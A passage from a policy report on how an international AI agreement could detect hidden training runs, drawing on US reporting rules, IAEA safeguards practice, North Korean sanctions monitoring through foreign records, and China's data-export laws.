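President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. An order Trump had signed in January 2021 still directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Nor had it finalised its September 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports from developers of powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's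 response to that proposal, recommended a register of large chip clusters and identity checks on American as well as foreign cloud customers. The register would have started at clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, whereas Scher and colleagues' treaty sets its limit at 16 H100s.

Congress has concentrated on export controls instead. Those controls cover shipping a chip to China but have not clearly covered renting the same chip to a Chinese company over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act to close this gap in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips. It would not itself require providers to report on their customers, although they would struggle to comply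 with a licensing rule without knowing who their customers were.

### A central clearing house

If several cloud companies and AI developers had to report, someone would need to combine their reports. In the United States, a non-profit organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, does this for reports of child sexual abuse material. Online platforms that find such material must by law report it to the National Center, which passes the reports to the police. The National Center received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. The statute also allows it to forward reports to certain foreign police forces.

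de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this "one potential model" for reporting people who misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure. A user whom one company bans can simply move to another company's model. A clearing house could warn the other companies, and it could collect failed attempts that never reach the news.

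The model also has a constitutional advantage. Platforms must report what they find but have no duty to search for it, so American courts have treated their searches as private actions outside the Fourth Amendment. One federal appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The clearing house itself may have less freedom to examine material. In 2016 another appeals court held that the National Center was a governmental body, so if it opened emails that the platform had not already examined, that could count as a government search.

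Companies can avoid having to make reports by not looking for reportable activity. De Mello Barreto notes that WhatsApp's encryption prevents Meta from finding abuse material in messages, and warns that AI companies could likewise move to systems they can't monitor. As an alternative, he considers compulsory record-keeping, which the Supreme Court upheld for banks in 1974. But chatbot conversations can be far more intimate than bank records and might receive stronger protection.

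Both problems are smaller for cloud rentals than for chatbots. A provider still has to count the hours it bills for, even if it encrypts customers' files so that its own staff can't read them, and those hours reveal nothing about anyone's private thoughts. However, a platform can often recognise abuse material by matching it with known images, while a large training run looks the same whether or not the developer has declared it. The clearing house would therefore have to hold the list of declarations and check training runs against it.

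### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Companies have reason to fear the cost. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that critics often call bank checks expensive and burdensome. They reply that their scheme would affect only a handful of customers at a few very large providers. That is a good answer if the threshold is set at the level of GPT-4, but it is much weaker at 10²⁴ operations, which a company can buy for about $1 million. It is weaker still if providers must report rentals under $100,000 to catch customers who split their orders. A verification scheme would need cheap, mostly automated checks for small customers and full investigations only for large ones.

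Differences between the laws add to the cost. In its note on the RAISE Act, the law firm Wiley describes New York's 72-hour deadline as another unique state standard, at odds with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, calls the three state laws substantially harmonised. All three let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead once the state has approved one, which would reduce duplication.

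Developers also worry that reports will leak trade secrets or show attackers where their security is weak. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and California's officials must consider trade secrets and security before they share one. These protections would reassure companies less if Scher and colleagues' technical body and, through it, Beijing also received the reports. A provider's report would be easier to defend if it contained only a customer's name, location and chip-hours, and nothing about how the model worked.

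Cloud customers may also object, since many chose a provider because it promised not to look at their work. Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash against any rule that gives providers access to code or data, so they rely on billing records and the layout of the rented machines. But even a list of who rents how much could reveal a start-up's plans to a competitor. Heim and colleagues add that foreign governments may hesitate to use American providers that report to the US government. These governments might worry less if the reports went to an international body with strict limits on their use, or more if a rival state had a seat on that body's board.

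### Developers that never appear

The developer in the example would have no reporting duty under any of the state laws, because its training run is a hundredth of the size they cover. The run is also a tenth of the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Even a much larger hidden run would carry little legal risk in California or New York, because the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, and a shell company would not meet the $500 million revenue threshold.

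The main gap in reporting by AI companies is that an undeclared programme appears only if it uses a firm that reports. Declared companies report on themselves, and cloud providers might one day report on their customers. A customer check could catch a developer that rents American chips, but not one that runs smuggled chips in its own building or rents from a provider in a country without such checks. Heim and colleagues consider it essential that many countries adopt such checks, because otherwise AI work would move to the places with the weakest oversight.

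Employees could reveal some of these programmes. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they warn the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. It protects only staff at developers large enough to be covered, and it doesn't list international bodies among those staff can warn, so an engineer who took evidence of a hidden training run straight to a verification body would need protection under another law.

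## The IAEA's use of information from states and third parties

If an engineer did take evidence of a hidden training run to a verification body, its staff would have to decide whether to believe it and what to do next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has faced this problem since the early 1990s. Its inspectors and the countries they inspect supply most of its information, but some comes from foreign intelligence services, satellite companies and manufacturers.

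### What the agency may ask for

The IAEA's 1956 Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone who works with that material. These rights apply only as far as a country's arrangement with the agency requires, which in practice means its safeguards agreement. The Statute is much weaker on information about other countries. Under Article VIII, members "should" provide whatever they judge helpful, so each government can withhold its intelligence.

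Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The IAEA then set up a unit to study open sources, began to use intelligence from its members, and in 1997 approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must also describe its nuclear research, its uranium mines and its trade in specialised equipment, and open more places to inspectors. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, and 144 with a protocol as well.

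| Information | Who supplies it | Must they? | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | The inspected country | Yes | Lists of AI chips and large training runs |
| Research, mining and equipment trade | The inspected country | Only under an Additional Protocol | Reports on chip factories and new data centres |
| Samples, measurements and camera footage | The agency's inspectors | The country must allow them | Readings from monitored data centres |
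| Refused purchase enquiries | Other governments and companies | No | Cloud or chip orders that a seller turned down |
| News, journals and satellite images | Publishers and image companies | Public, or for sale | The same |
| Intelligence | Other governments | No | The same |

According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), countries sent the agency about 700,000 accounting entries a year, compared with about 150 reports of refused purchase enquiries. Intelligence also made up a very small share of the information it received, but is valuable because it can point to a place that no declaration mentions.

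### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign. Separation leaves radioactive waste, and the make-up of both the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and when the separation took place. Inspectors sampled both. According to a report published by the IAEA, the plutonium didn't match the declared history of the fuel or the waste. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared.

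More waste would show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite images showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex where North Korea might be hiding it. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies them as Building 500 and the "Old Waste Site". In an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the agency's Board of Governors saw images of the waste site before and after somebody covered it with earth and grass and planted trees there.

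The agency's head, Hans Blix, first asked for an informal visit because he thought North Korea would accept it more easily. When that failed, he sent a mission to Pyongyang in January 1993, and on 9 February he formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allows one when the agency considers a country's information inadequate for its work, so Blix didn't have to prove a violation. He told the UN Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA, that the agency had never before requested a special inspection at an undeclared site.

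According to another IAEA document, North Korea offered to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access. On 25 February the Board urged it to cooperate, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993), the Board considered the finding that the country was in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, 51 days after Blix's request. In May the UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme and postponed the question of the programme's past. The agency never carried out the special inspection.

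Inspectors used the satellite images to decide where to look, but the case against North Korea rested on the samples and on its refusal to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an AI agreement could similarly treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation, or make it a breach in itself. That would help a verification body that had good reason for suspicion but no access to the suspect's computers.

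However, an AI verification body would have less time than the IAEA did. North Korea could plant trees over its waste, but it couldn't change the composition of the plutonium it had already handed over. An AI developer can delete its logs and reassign its chips the next day. In 51 days, the shell company in the earlier example could have finished two 23-day training runs. Records held by the developer's bank and cloud provider would probably be the most durable evidence, because the developer can't delete them.

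### Disputed intelligence on Iran

Documents are harder for the IAEA to check than nuclear material such as plutonium. For years, other governments gave the agency documents suggesting that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, which Iran called forgeries. In 2008, inspectors questioned Iran about some documents they couldn't give it, because the governments that held them had shown them to the agency without handing them over.

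Governments that give the IAEA intelligence often insist on anonymity, according to Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official cited in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026). Rauf argues that the agency can use such material to ask questions but needs other evidence before it goes further. Suppliers may also make material public for their own reasons. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document to the Associated Press to strengthen the case against Iran's nuclear programme. Some people in Vienna suspected that the leakers wanted to block a negotiated solution, according to Carnegie Endowment (2012).

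The same argument returned after 2018, when Israel announced that its agents had taken a nuclear archive from Tehran. Iran said it had no duty to answer agency questions based on papers from foreign intelligence services. An article in Russia in Global Affairs argues that, whether or not the archive is genuine, the dispute showed that member states had no trusted procedure for handling such information.

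Inspectors could at least test some of the claims. They took samples at several places in Iran and found particles of processed uranium that it had not declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The particles were evidence regardless of why governments had supplied the tip. A leaked spreadsheet of chip rentals cannot be tested this way. Investigators would have to compare it with the cloud provider's bills or the bank's records, and a verification body could not demand either.

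### Checking a tip and protecting its source

The agency's 2014 document describes how its staff assess outside information. Specialists first consider whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the subject matters for safeguards, then compare the information with other records. For instance, they check a country's declared stocks of depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding. The directory was made for another purpose, but it can reveal uranium that a government did not declare, by mistake or on purpose.

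For each country with a safeguards agreement, a team of specialists compares all the available information, and other officials review the team's report. The IAEA acknowledges that some tips have lacked credibility while others have proved accurate. When a tip passes these checks, the agency always approaches the accused government first, for instance by writing to ask for an explanation. It can follow up with an inspection. Most cases end once the agency has assessed the tip and resolved the concern.

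Even writing to a government reveals part of what the agency knows. Its staff have to give the government enough detail to answer, but not enough to identify the source, and an information supplier that demands secrecy can limit what they show. A verification body would face the same problem with a bank report. If it named the shell company in a letter to the developer's government, that government could work out which bank had reported the company.

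IAEA staff can open sensitive files only if their work requires it. The safeguards department has its own computer network, which logs all activity. Employees remain bound to secrecy after they leave, and the Statute forbids them to take instructions from governments. The Board receives findings and the reasons for them, but does not have free access to the files. Scher and colleagues borrow from the IAEA in their draft treaty, but they would have their technical body pass everything to its leading members. The IAEA's practice of withholding files from its members would be a better model for bank and platform records.

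### Russia's objections to the state-level approach

The agency used to plan inspections mainly by type of facility, so similar reactors in two countries received similar checks. Under its "state-level concept", a term it has used since 2004, it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and concentrates on the quickest routes to a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* traces the idea to special arrangements for countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activity. Planners also consider outside information, and some governments feared that a hostile neighbour could use a false tip to trigger an inspection.

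Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, set out Russia's objections at a symposium in Vienna. He accepted that the agency had the right to use all relevant information, including material from third parties. But he warned that interested parties might make false allegations to put political pressure on a country, and feared that intelligence services might use the agency to check their own reports. He wanted the agency to accept outside information only if the supplier gave it openly and officially. The agency should then disclose the source and defend the information before the Board. He also wanted accused countries to be able to answer in public.

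These rules would protect countries from anonymous accusations, but they would also stop many accurate tips. An intelligence service that had to name itself might expose an informant or an intercepted phone line, and a whistleblower who was named might go to prison. Berdennikov made a stronger complaint, that the agency's staff alone decided which information to trust. Carnegie Endowment (2014) called Russia's questions good and said the agency had to answer them to governments' satisfaction if the concept was to develop further.

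Russia had already tried to put its demand into a General Conference resolution that September. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), Russia proposed that the agency be ready to defend its information in an open Board discussion when it suspected undeclared work in a country without an Additional Protocol. The American delegate said this went beyond what the Board had discussed. Australia would accept only wording that matched the agency's own document, and Sweden didn't want text that would deepen the split. Belarus supported Russia's reasoning, and Argentina still had legal and technical concerns. Brazil suggested listing the assurances the agency had already given.

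Governments settled on a version of Brazil's idea and adopted the resolution by consensus. The IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024) repeats the resolution's main terms. The state-level concept creates no new rights or duties, and the agency may use the information it gathers only for safeguards under the country's own agreement. The agency must rely on "rigorously reviewed and validated information" and agree with the country on practical arrangements for new measures in the field. Russia wanted the agency to be required to name its sources, but the resolution doesn't require this.

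The concept has since caused less disruption than its critics feared. By June 2025 the agency had applied its revised method to 45 countries, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. Experts from Russia and other countries helped develop the method. However, all 45 countries had an Additional Protocol and a clean record, so their experience is little guide to how the agency would treat a country that others accused of cheating.

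An AI agreement could adopt the limit on what information may be used for almost unchanged, and European governments would probably require something like it before sharing personal data. Before the first accusation, the agreement's drafters should also decide who may see a tip. The IAEA's members argued about this only after the Iranian case had divided them.

### Refused purchase enquiries

The IAEA comes closest to collecting private business records when it asks about suspicious purchase enquiries. In 2004 investigators exposed the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which had bought parts for uranium centrifuges from ordinary manufacturers in several countries. In 2005 the General Conference invited governments to share information about purchase enquiries and refused exports. The agency also began asking manufacturers, with their governments' agreement, to report suspicious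 enquiries voluntarily.

For example, a pump maker might receive an email from a trading company that wants vacuum pumps suitable for enriching uranium but won't name the final user. The pump maker refuses the order and passes on the specification, the email address and the delivery address. Although no goods or money changed hands, the agency's analysts can use these details to check whether the same buyer has approached other firms and whether the pumps fit anything the country has declared.

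The agency's 150 reports a year are few enough for analysts to read every one. American firms file that many suspicious-activity reports (SARs) about every 16 minutes. The agency gets fewer partly because few companies make centrifuge parts and their engineers know what the parts are for. Few companies make advanced AI chips either, so a similar scheme could work for large chip purchases. It would work less well for chip rentals, because a shell company's order looks like any other start-up's and the cloud provider would have no reason to refuse it.

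A similar arrangement for AI could start in the United States without a new law, because the Stored Communications Act already lets cloud providers voluntarily share customer records with a verification body. Providers worried about their contracts could begin by reporting orders they had turned down, since those would involve no paying customer.

### Which methods would suit AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail. Its ratings of how easy each tool would be to introduce are Krawec's own judgements.

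A public database of AI news, research papers, patents and chip shipments received the highest rating. The IAEA's equivalent collects new items twice a day and ranks them by likely relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding them. Voluntary reports from AI developers received a medium rating, because companies might make them to avoid stricter laws. Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data centre received the lowest rating, because they require a central authority with power over companies.

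For undeclared programmes, the order of usefulness is probably reversed. A developer hiding a training run won't publish a paper about it or volunteer a report. But investigators could compare a tip with a full inventory of chips, as the IAEA compared plutonium samples with North Korea's declaration. Krawec also recommends comparing several independent streams of information, and this is the IAEA method most worth copying. For example, if an exporter recorded shipping 1,000 chips to a country that had declared only 600, the discrepancy would be suspicious.

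The IAEA has no power to demand a bank's payment records or a platform's login data. Its right to "all data" concerns nuclear material and facilities under safeguards, and it deals with governments rather than companies in other countries. To learn who paid for a shipment of pumps, it would need help from a government or a company. The UN's sanctions monitors, who are separate from the agency, have done more of this work. A verification body with only the IAEA's powers would depend on national authorities for nearly all the records in the shell company's case.

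The agency also works on a slower timetable. It calls a route to a weapon "near term" if a country could complete it within two years, while the shell company needs only 23 days. A verification body would need to send its first questions within days of a tip, or have companies preserve their records while it checked the tip.

The IAEA's voting rules would help a verification body more. Its Board decides most questions by a simple majority, so no country has a veto on them. In June 2026 the Board passed a resolution telling Iran to account for its enriched uranium, although Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Exchange Monitor, 2026). In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either leading power could have stopped such a resolution.

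Neither the United States nor China has accepted the IAEA's full safeguards system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, and the agency checks only material at facilities it selects from those they offer under their voluntary agreements. The agency has therefore never had to search for undeclared nuclear work in the two countries that an AI agreement would most need to cover.

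## Monitoring North Korea through records held abroad

The UN's sanctions monitors had no more power over banks and companies than the IAEA has, but the monitors regularly wrote to them asking for records. One of the countries they monitored was North Korea, which lets very few of its people use the global internet. It refused the IAEA a special inspection in 1993 and expelled the agency's last inspectors in 2009. Yet much of its foreign income passes through other countries' job sites, payment companies and banks, so its case gives some idea of how much monitors can learn from foreign records about a government that hides its own.

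### A panel that could only ask

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, and a committee of Council members oversees them. In June 2009 the Council gave the committee a Panel of Experts to "gather, examine and analyze information" from governments, UN bodies and other interested parties. The Panel eventually had eight members, including a Russian and a Chinese expert. It published two reports a year, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025).

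The sanctions bind every UN member, but the duty to help the Panel was much weaker. When the Security Council renewed the Panel's mandate in 2014, it only "urged" governments and others to cooperate (UN News, *DPR Korea*, 2014). The Panel couldn't subpoena a bank, search an office or punish a company for ignoring its requests.

The UN Panel of Experts requested information by letter. If a bank account turned up in a North Korean deal, for example, the Panel might ask the bank or the bank's government for the account holder's name, the contract or an explanation. It published many of the replies in its reports and noted when someone hadn't answered. Those notes identify particular refusals but don't give an overall response rate. According to its 2011 report, the Panel also inspected seized goods and interviewed experts.

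Governments volunteered information too. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) describes evidence in the Panel's last report about the Angara, a ship known for carrying ammunition. In September 2023 the ship delivered 300 containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to a Russian naval site. Other information suggested that the cargo was explosive and went on by rail towards the Ukrainian front. The Panel had not seen inside the containers, but the information from member states made an arms shipment very likely.

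### Russia's veto and the new team

On 28 March 2024, three weeks after that report, Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Russia and China had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year. The analyst writing for 38 North thinks Russia wanted to silence a panel that had documented Russia's own violations. The Panel closed on 30 April. The sanctions remain in force and the committee still exists, but it no longer has investigators.

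The Panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so Russia could end the monitoring by blocking one renewal. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving a verification body a permanent mandate that members would have to vote to end.

About 50 countries called for monitoring to continue, but NK News' *Momentum to replace UN panel on North Korea sanctions has fizzled* reported within three months that the search for a UN replacement had stalled. In October 2024, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. Its members include the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France.

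The MSMT has published three reports. The first, in May 2025, covered the arms and troops North Korea sent to Russia and the fuel and weapons Russia sent back, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and remote IT workers. The third, in September 2026, covered North Korean labour abroad.

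### One company's borrowed accounts

North Korea's IT workers are programmers who take remote jobs under false names and hand over most of their pay. Since December 2019, UN sanctions have required governments to send home North Koreans earning income in their countries. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) follows several groups of these workers, including one in Russia that belongs to the North Korean company Amnokgang Technology Corporation.

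Amnokgang's programmers needed accounts in other people's names to collect their pay. According to one of the 11 governments, a woman in Argentina set up more than 20 accounts at Payoneer, a payment company popular with freelancers. She ran them for two North Korean workers, one at Amnokgang and one at another company. Most of the account holders were Argentines she paid for the use of their identities. She also helped the workers get past security questions and two-factor checks.

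Amnokgang still had trouble with blocked payments and suspended accounts. In mid-2024 a collaborator in Vietnam opened an account for it at an American financial institution, with an Argentine named as the beneficiary. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025 the same collaborator helped Amnokgang turn more than $2 million into cryptocurrency. IT workers had directly earned about $300,000 of that, or nearly 15%.

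Payoneer might have seen only Argentine freelancers, and the American institution might have seen only an Argentine customer. Someone had to combine their records to see that a North Korean company was behind both. The table shows where the evidence in this and similar cases came from.

| Record | Who held it | How it reached the MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance profiles and sign-up details | Upwork and other job platforms | Upwork contributed directly; an unnamed company described how workers pass identity checks |
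| Payment accounts | Payoneer | A government supplied the case; Payoneer told the MSMT's members that it had closed the listed accounts |
| Bank account | A financial institution in the United States | A government supplied the details |
| Job applications and login credentials | Employers and recruitment sites | The security company Mandiant analysed them for the report |
| Cryptocurrency transfers | Public ledgers, with customer names held by exchanges | Governments and the analysis company Chainalysis traced them |
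| Employment and tax fraud | Employers and American agencies | The US Justice Department published the results of a prosecution |

The report doesn't explain how the governments obtained the payment and bank details. They could have come from the companies, a court order or a spy. A verification body that wants to copy the method could use only the first two, and it could get a court order only through a national authority.

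The job platforms could find some links in their own records. Gmail ignores dots in the first part of an address, so one person can open several accounts on a platform using different versions of the same address. A platform that removes the dots before comparing accounts will catch this. Mandiant found one worker who had at least 12 invented identities and used some of them as references for the others.

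### An address in Arizona

Internet addresses were less useful to investigators, because the workers borrowed those as well. Christina Chapman, an American who pleaded guilty in 2025, kept American employers' laptops at her home in Arizona. North Koreans controlled the laptops from abroad, but to the employers they appeared to be logging in from the United States. Between 2020 and 2023, her scheme placed workers at more than 300 companies, used over 70 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million.

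Ukrainian brokers sell a similar service. A customer typically pays $120 to $160 for a set of verified accounts, and brokers also provide access to a local laptop, phone number and home internet address. A login record then gives the laptop's true location but no information about the person using it. If the developer in the earlier example bought one package for each of its 300 platform accounts, it could hide the accounts' operators in the same way for about $36,000 to $48,000.

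In the Chapman case, prosecutors could use evidence that the MSMT had no power to demand, including false information given to the tax and immigration authorities. The MSMT then used the public court documents. An AI verification body could use court documents in the same way, but it would have to wait for a case to become public.

Analysts at 38 North also found evidence by chance, when they were able to read instructions for animation work on a cloud storage server that North Koreans had configured badly. The files showed that North Koreans had worked on projects for companies including Amazon and HBO Max, apparently without those companies knowing. One of the MSMT's governments used the findings to locate a studio in the Chinese city of Dalian.

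### Counting the workers and the money

The MSMT estimated that between 1,000 and 2,000 North Korean IT workers were abroad in early 2025, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China, and that another 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. In 2023 the Panel had reported an estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 abroad. Some workers went home during and after the pandemic, but the difference between the estimates also reflects how hard it is to count people who work under false identities.

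The revenue estimates are just as imprecise. The MSMT estimates that IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. It also estimates that workers abroad earn about $10,000 a month on average and says that those at home may earn about the same. At that rate, the 1,450 to 3,200 workers it estimates would bring in $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely overlaps with its revenue range. Earning $800 million would take about 6,700 workers.

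The MSMT calls the headcount conservative, so it may be too low, or the upper revenue figure may be too high. The Panel's older headcount would fit the revenue better. Either way, the monitors could trace individual accounts in detail without knowing the size of the whole operation.

MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) has a similar problem. It counts between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean labourers in at least 17 countries and estimates that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some IT workers may be in both reports, so the totals can't simply be added together.

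The figures for stolen cryptocurrency come from better records, because most of the ledgers on which it moves are public. The MSMT attributed thefts of at least $1.19 billion to North Korea in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single exchange, Bybit. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) gives a later American figure of more than $2 billion for all of 2025.

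Tracing the Bybit money didn't necessarily stop the thieves from cashing it out. By September 2025 they had probably converted all of it. They used brokers in China, Russia and elsewhere, and often received the proceeds through Chinese bank cards in other people's names. Investigators could see on the ledger which addresses held the coins, but they needed exchanges and banks to identify the people behind those addresses.

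### What the coalition gained and lost

The MSMT has no more legal power over companies than the Panel had, and it isn't part of the network through which financial intelligence units exchange bank reports. Its advantage is that its members have large intelligence services and can decide together what to publish. Russia and China can't block a report or end the team's mandate.

Outsiders, however, find the evidence harder to check. Many footnotes in the October 2025 report cite only information from a "Participating State", without naming the state or describing the original record. The MSMT says it compared its findings with several sources and has high confidence in them. A reader can verify the court cases and much of the cryptocurrency tracing, but has to take many bank details on trust.

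38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the MSMT report one of the most detailed accounts of the subject, but criticises it for listing many ways workers receive and move their pay without showing how these fit together. A government with few investigators would therefore struggle to work out which brokers or payment services to tackle first.

The team also has less standing than a UN body. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says some Council members seem to think the team lacks the authority of a panel appointed by the Council, and suggests adding members to the team and explaining more about how it works. North Korea rejects the team completely. It called the team's activities "illegal" in January 2026 (Daily Maverick, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*) and in September called the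 MSMT a "ghost group" backed by Washington (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

North Korea had little regard for the Panel either, so the reaction of other countries is a better test. Before publishing its labour report, the MSMT warned 35 governments that it would name them and gave them a chance to respond. It printed the replies that contained new information or described action.

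By July 2026, Argentina, Pakistan, Vietnam and Laos had taken meaningful steps in response to the team's IT-worker report, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). The article mistakenly attributes the team's report to the UN. Argentina opened an investigation into the woman behind the Payoneer accounts and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger who had supplied identity papers.

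China has been much less responsive, although it hosts most of the workers. MSMT members gave it names, passport details and bank account numbers, but the October 2025 report says China did not indicate that it had acted on this information. China did send groups of North Koreans home in 2024, but the MSMT says about 10,000 new labourers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

The team's members can also impose their own sanctions. In October 2026 they and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures over North Korea's hacking and overseas workers. North Korea replied that pressure would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

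A coalition could monitor an AI agreement in the same way if the parties failed to set up a common body. It could start quickly and wouldn't need anyone's permission to study its own members' records. But China would have good reason to distrust a team of American allies, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese team's unsourced claims about an American laboratory.

### Activity that stays at home

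The MSMT knows much less about what happens inside North Korea. Its report gives bank card numbers and street addresses for some of the workers in China, but for those at home it mostly has pictures of buildings labeled "likely" facilities. The workers at home are still partly visible because their customers are abroad. They may even depend more on foreign helpers than the workers in China do, since they need someone else to find them jobs and move their pay.

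Network operators might be able to fill some of the gaps. Companies including China Unicom and Russia's TransTeleKom have worked to improve North Korea's internet connections, and an operator carrying the traffic could record how much data left the country and where it went. The MSMT would need Chinese or Russian cooperation to get those records.

North Korea's use of foreign AI services also leaves records. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean hackers had used its tools to debug code and research cryptocurrency. The company could see this because the hackers had accounts with it. A group that ran its own model on its own computers would leave no such records.

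The nuclear programme is a better guide to how a self-contained AI programme might look from outside. It has needed foreign parts and money, and the Panel documented some of both. Yet in April 2026, after almost two decades of UN sanctions, the head of the IAEA could estimate the arsenal only at "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report. Foreign payment records can't show how many weapons a factory has assembled, and they would be no better at showing what AI models engineers had trained on chips already in the country.

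North Korea is also an unusually favourable case for this kind of monitoring. It is poor and uses its IT workers to earn foreign money, so they can't avoid foreign customers. A richer government could pay its engineers in its own currency and build a model that it never sold abroad. The published cases include only workers who were caught, so a verification body can't use them to estimate what share of such activity it would find.

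If the hypothetical developer bought 1,000 chips and installed them at home instead of renting them abroad, the records of the purchase and shipment might be the last ones held outside the country. Investigators would have to connect those records to the real buyer, and even then they would not know whether the chips had trained a banned model.

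## China's data laws and closed internet

Unlike North Korean programmers, who have to find customers and collect their pay abroad, a Chinese developer could do almost everything at home. China has its own cloud companies, social networks, banks and payment apps, and more than 1.1 billion internet users. Chinese law also forbids these companies to give their records to foreign authorities without official permission. If the developer in the earlier example were Chinese, investigators could trace its use of foreign services, but they would need Beijing's consent to get records from Chinese companies.

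### Data stored in China

The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. Article 36, in a translation on the Cyber Policy Portal, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. It covers every kind of data, so a list of rented machines has the same protection as a bank statement. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that it also binds multinational companies operating in China. Violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021).

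Article 36 allows cooperation by requiring the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An AI agreement that China had ratified would be one of those treaties, but Chinese officials would still decide on each request and could refuse.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same rule to personal information. The maximum fine under that law is much higher, at 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Article 38 lets companies send personal information abroad under the terms of a treaty, which would help a verification body if the AI agreement contained such terms.

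Both laws refer to foreign judicial and law-enforcement authorities, and a verification body is neither, so a lawyer could argue that a Chinese cloud company is free to answer its requests for data. Few companies would take that risk, because China's secrecy laws apply whoever is asking. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation outside China, normally with five to ten years in prison and in the worst cases with life. State secrets can include information about science, technology and the economy. Since May 2024 the State Secrets Law has also required government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified but could cause harm if leaked.

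The Counter-Espionage Law is even broader. Since July 2023 its definition of spying has covered illegally providing any documents or data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. An inventory of chips in a state-backed data centre could easily qualify.

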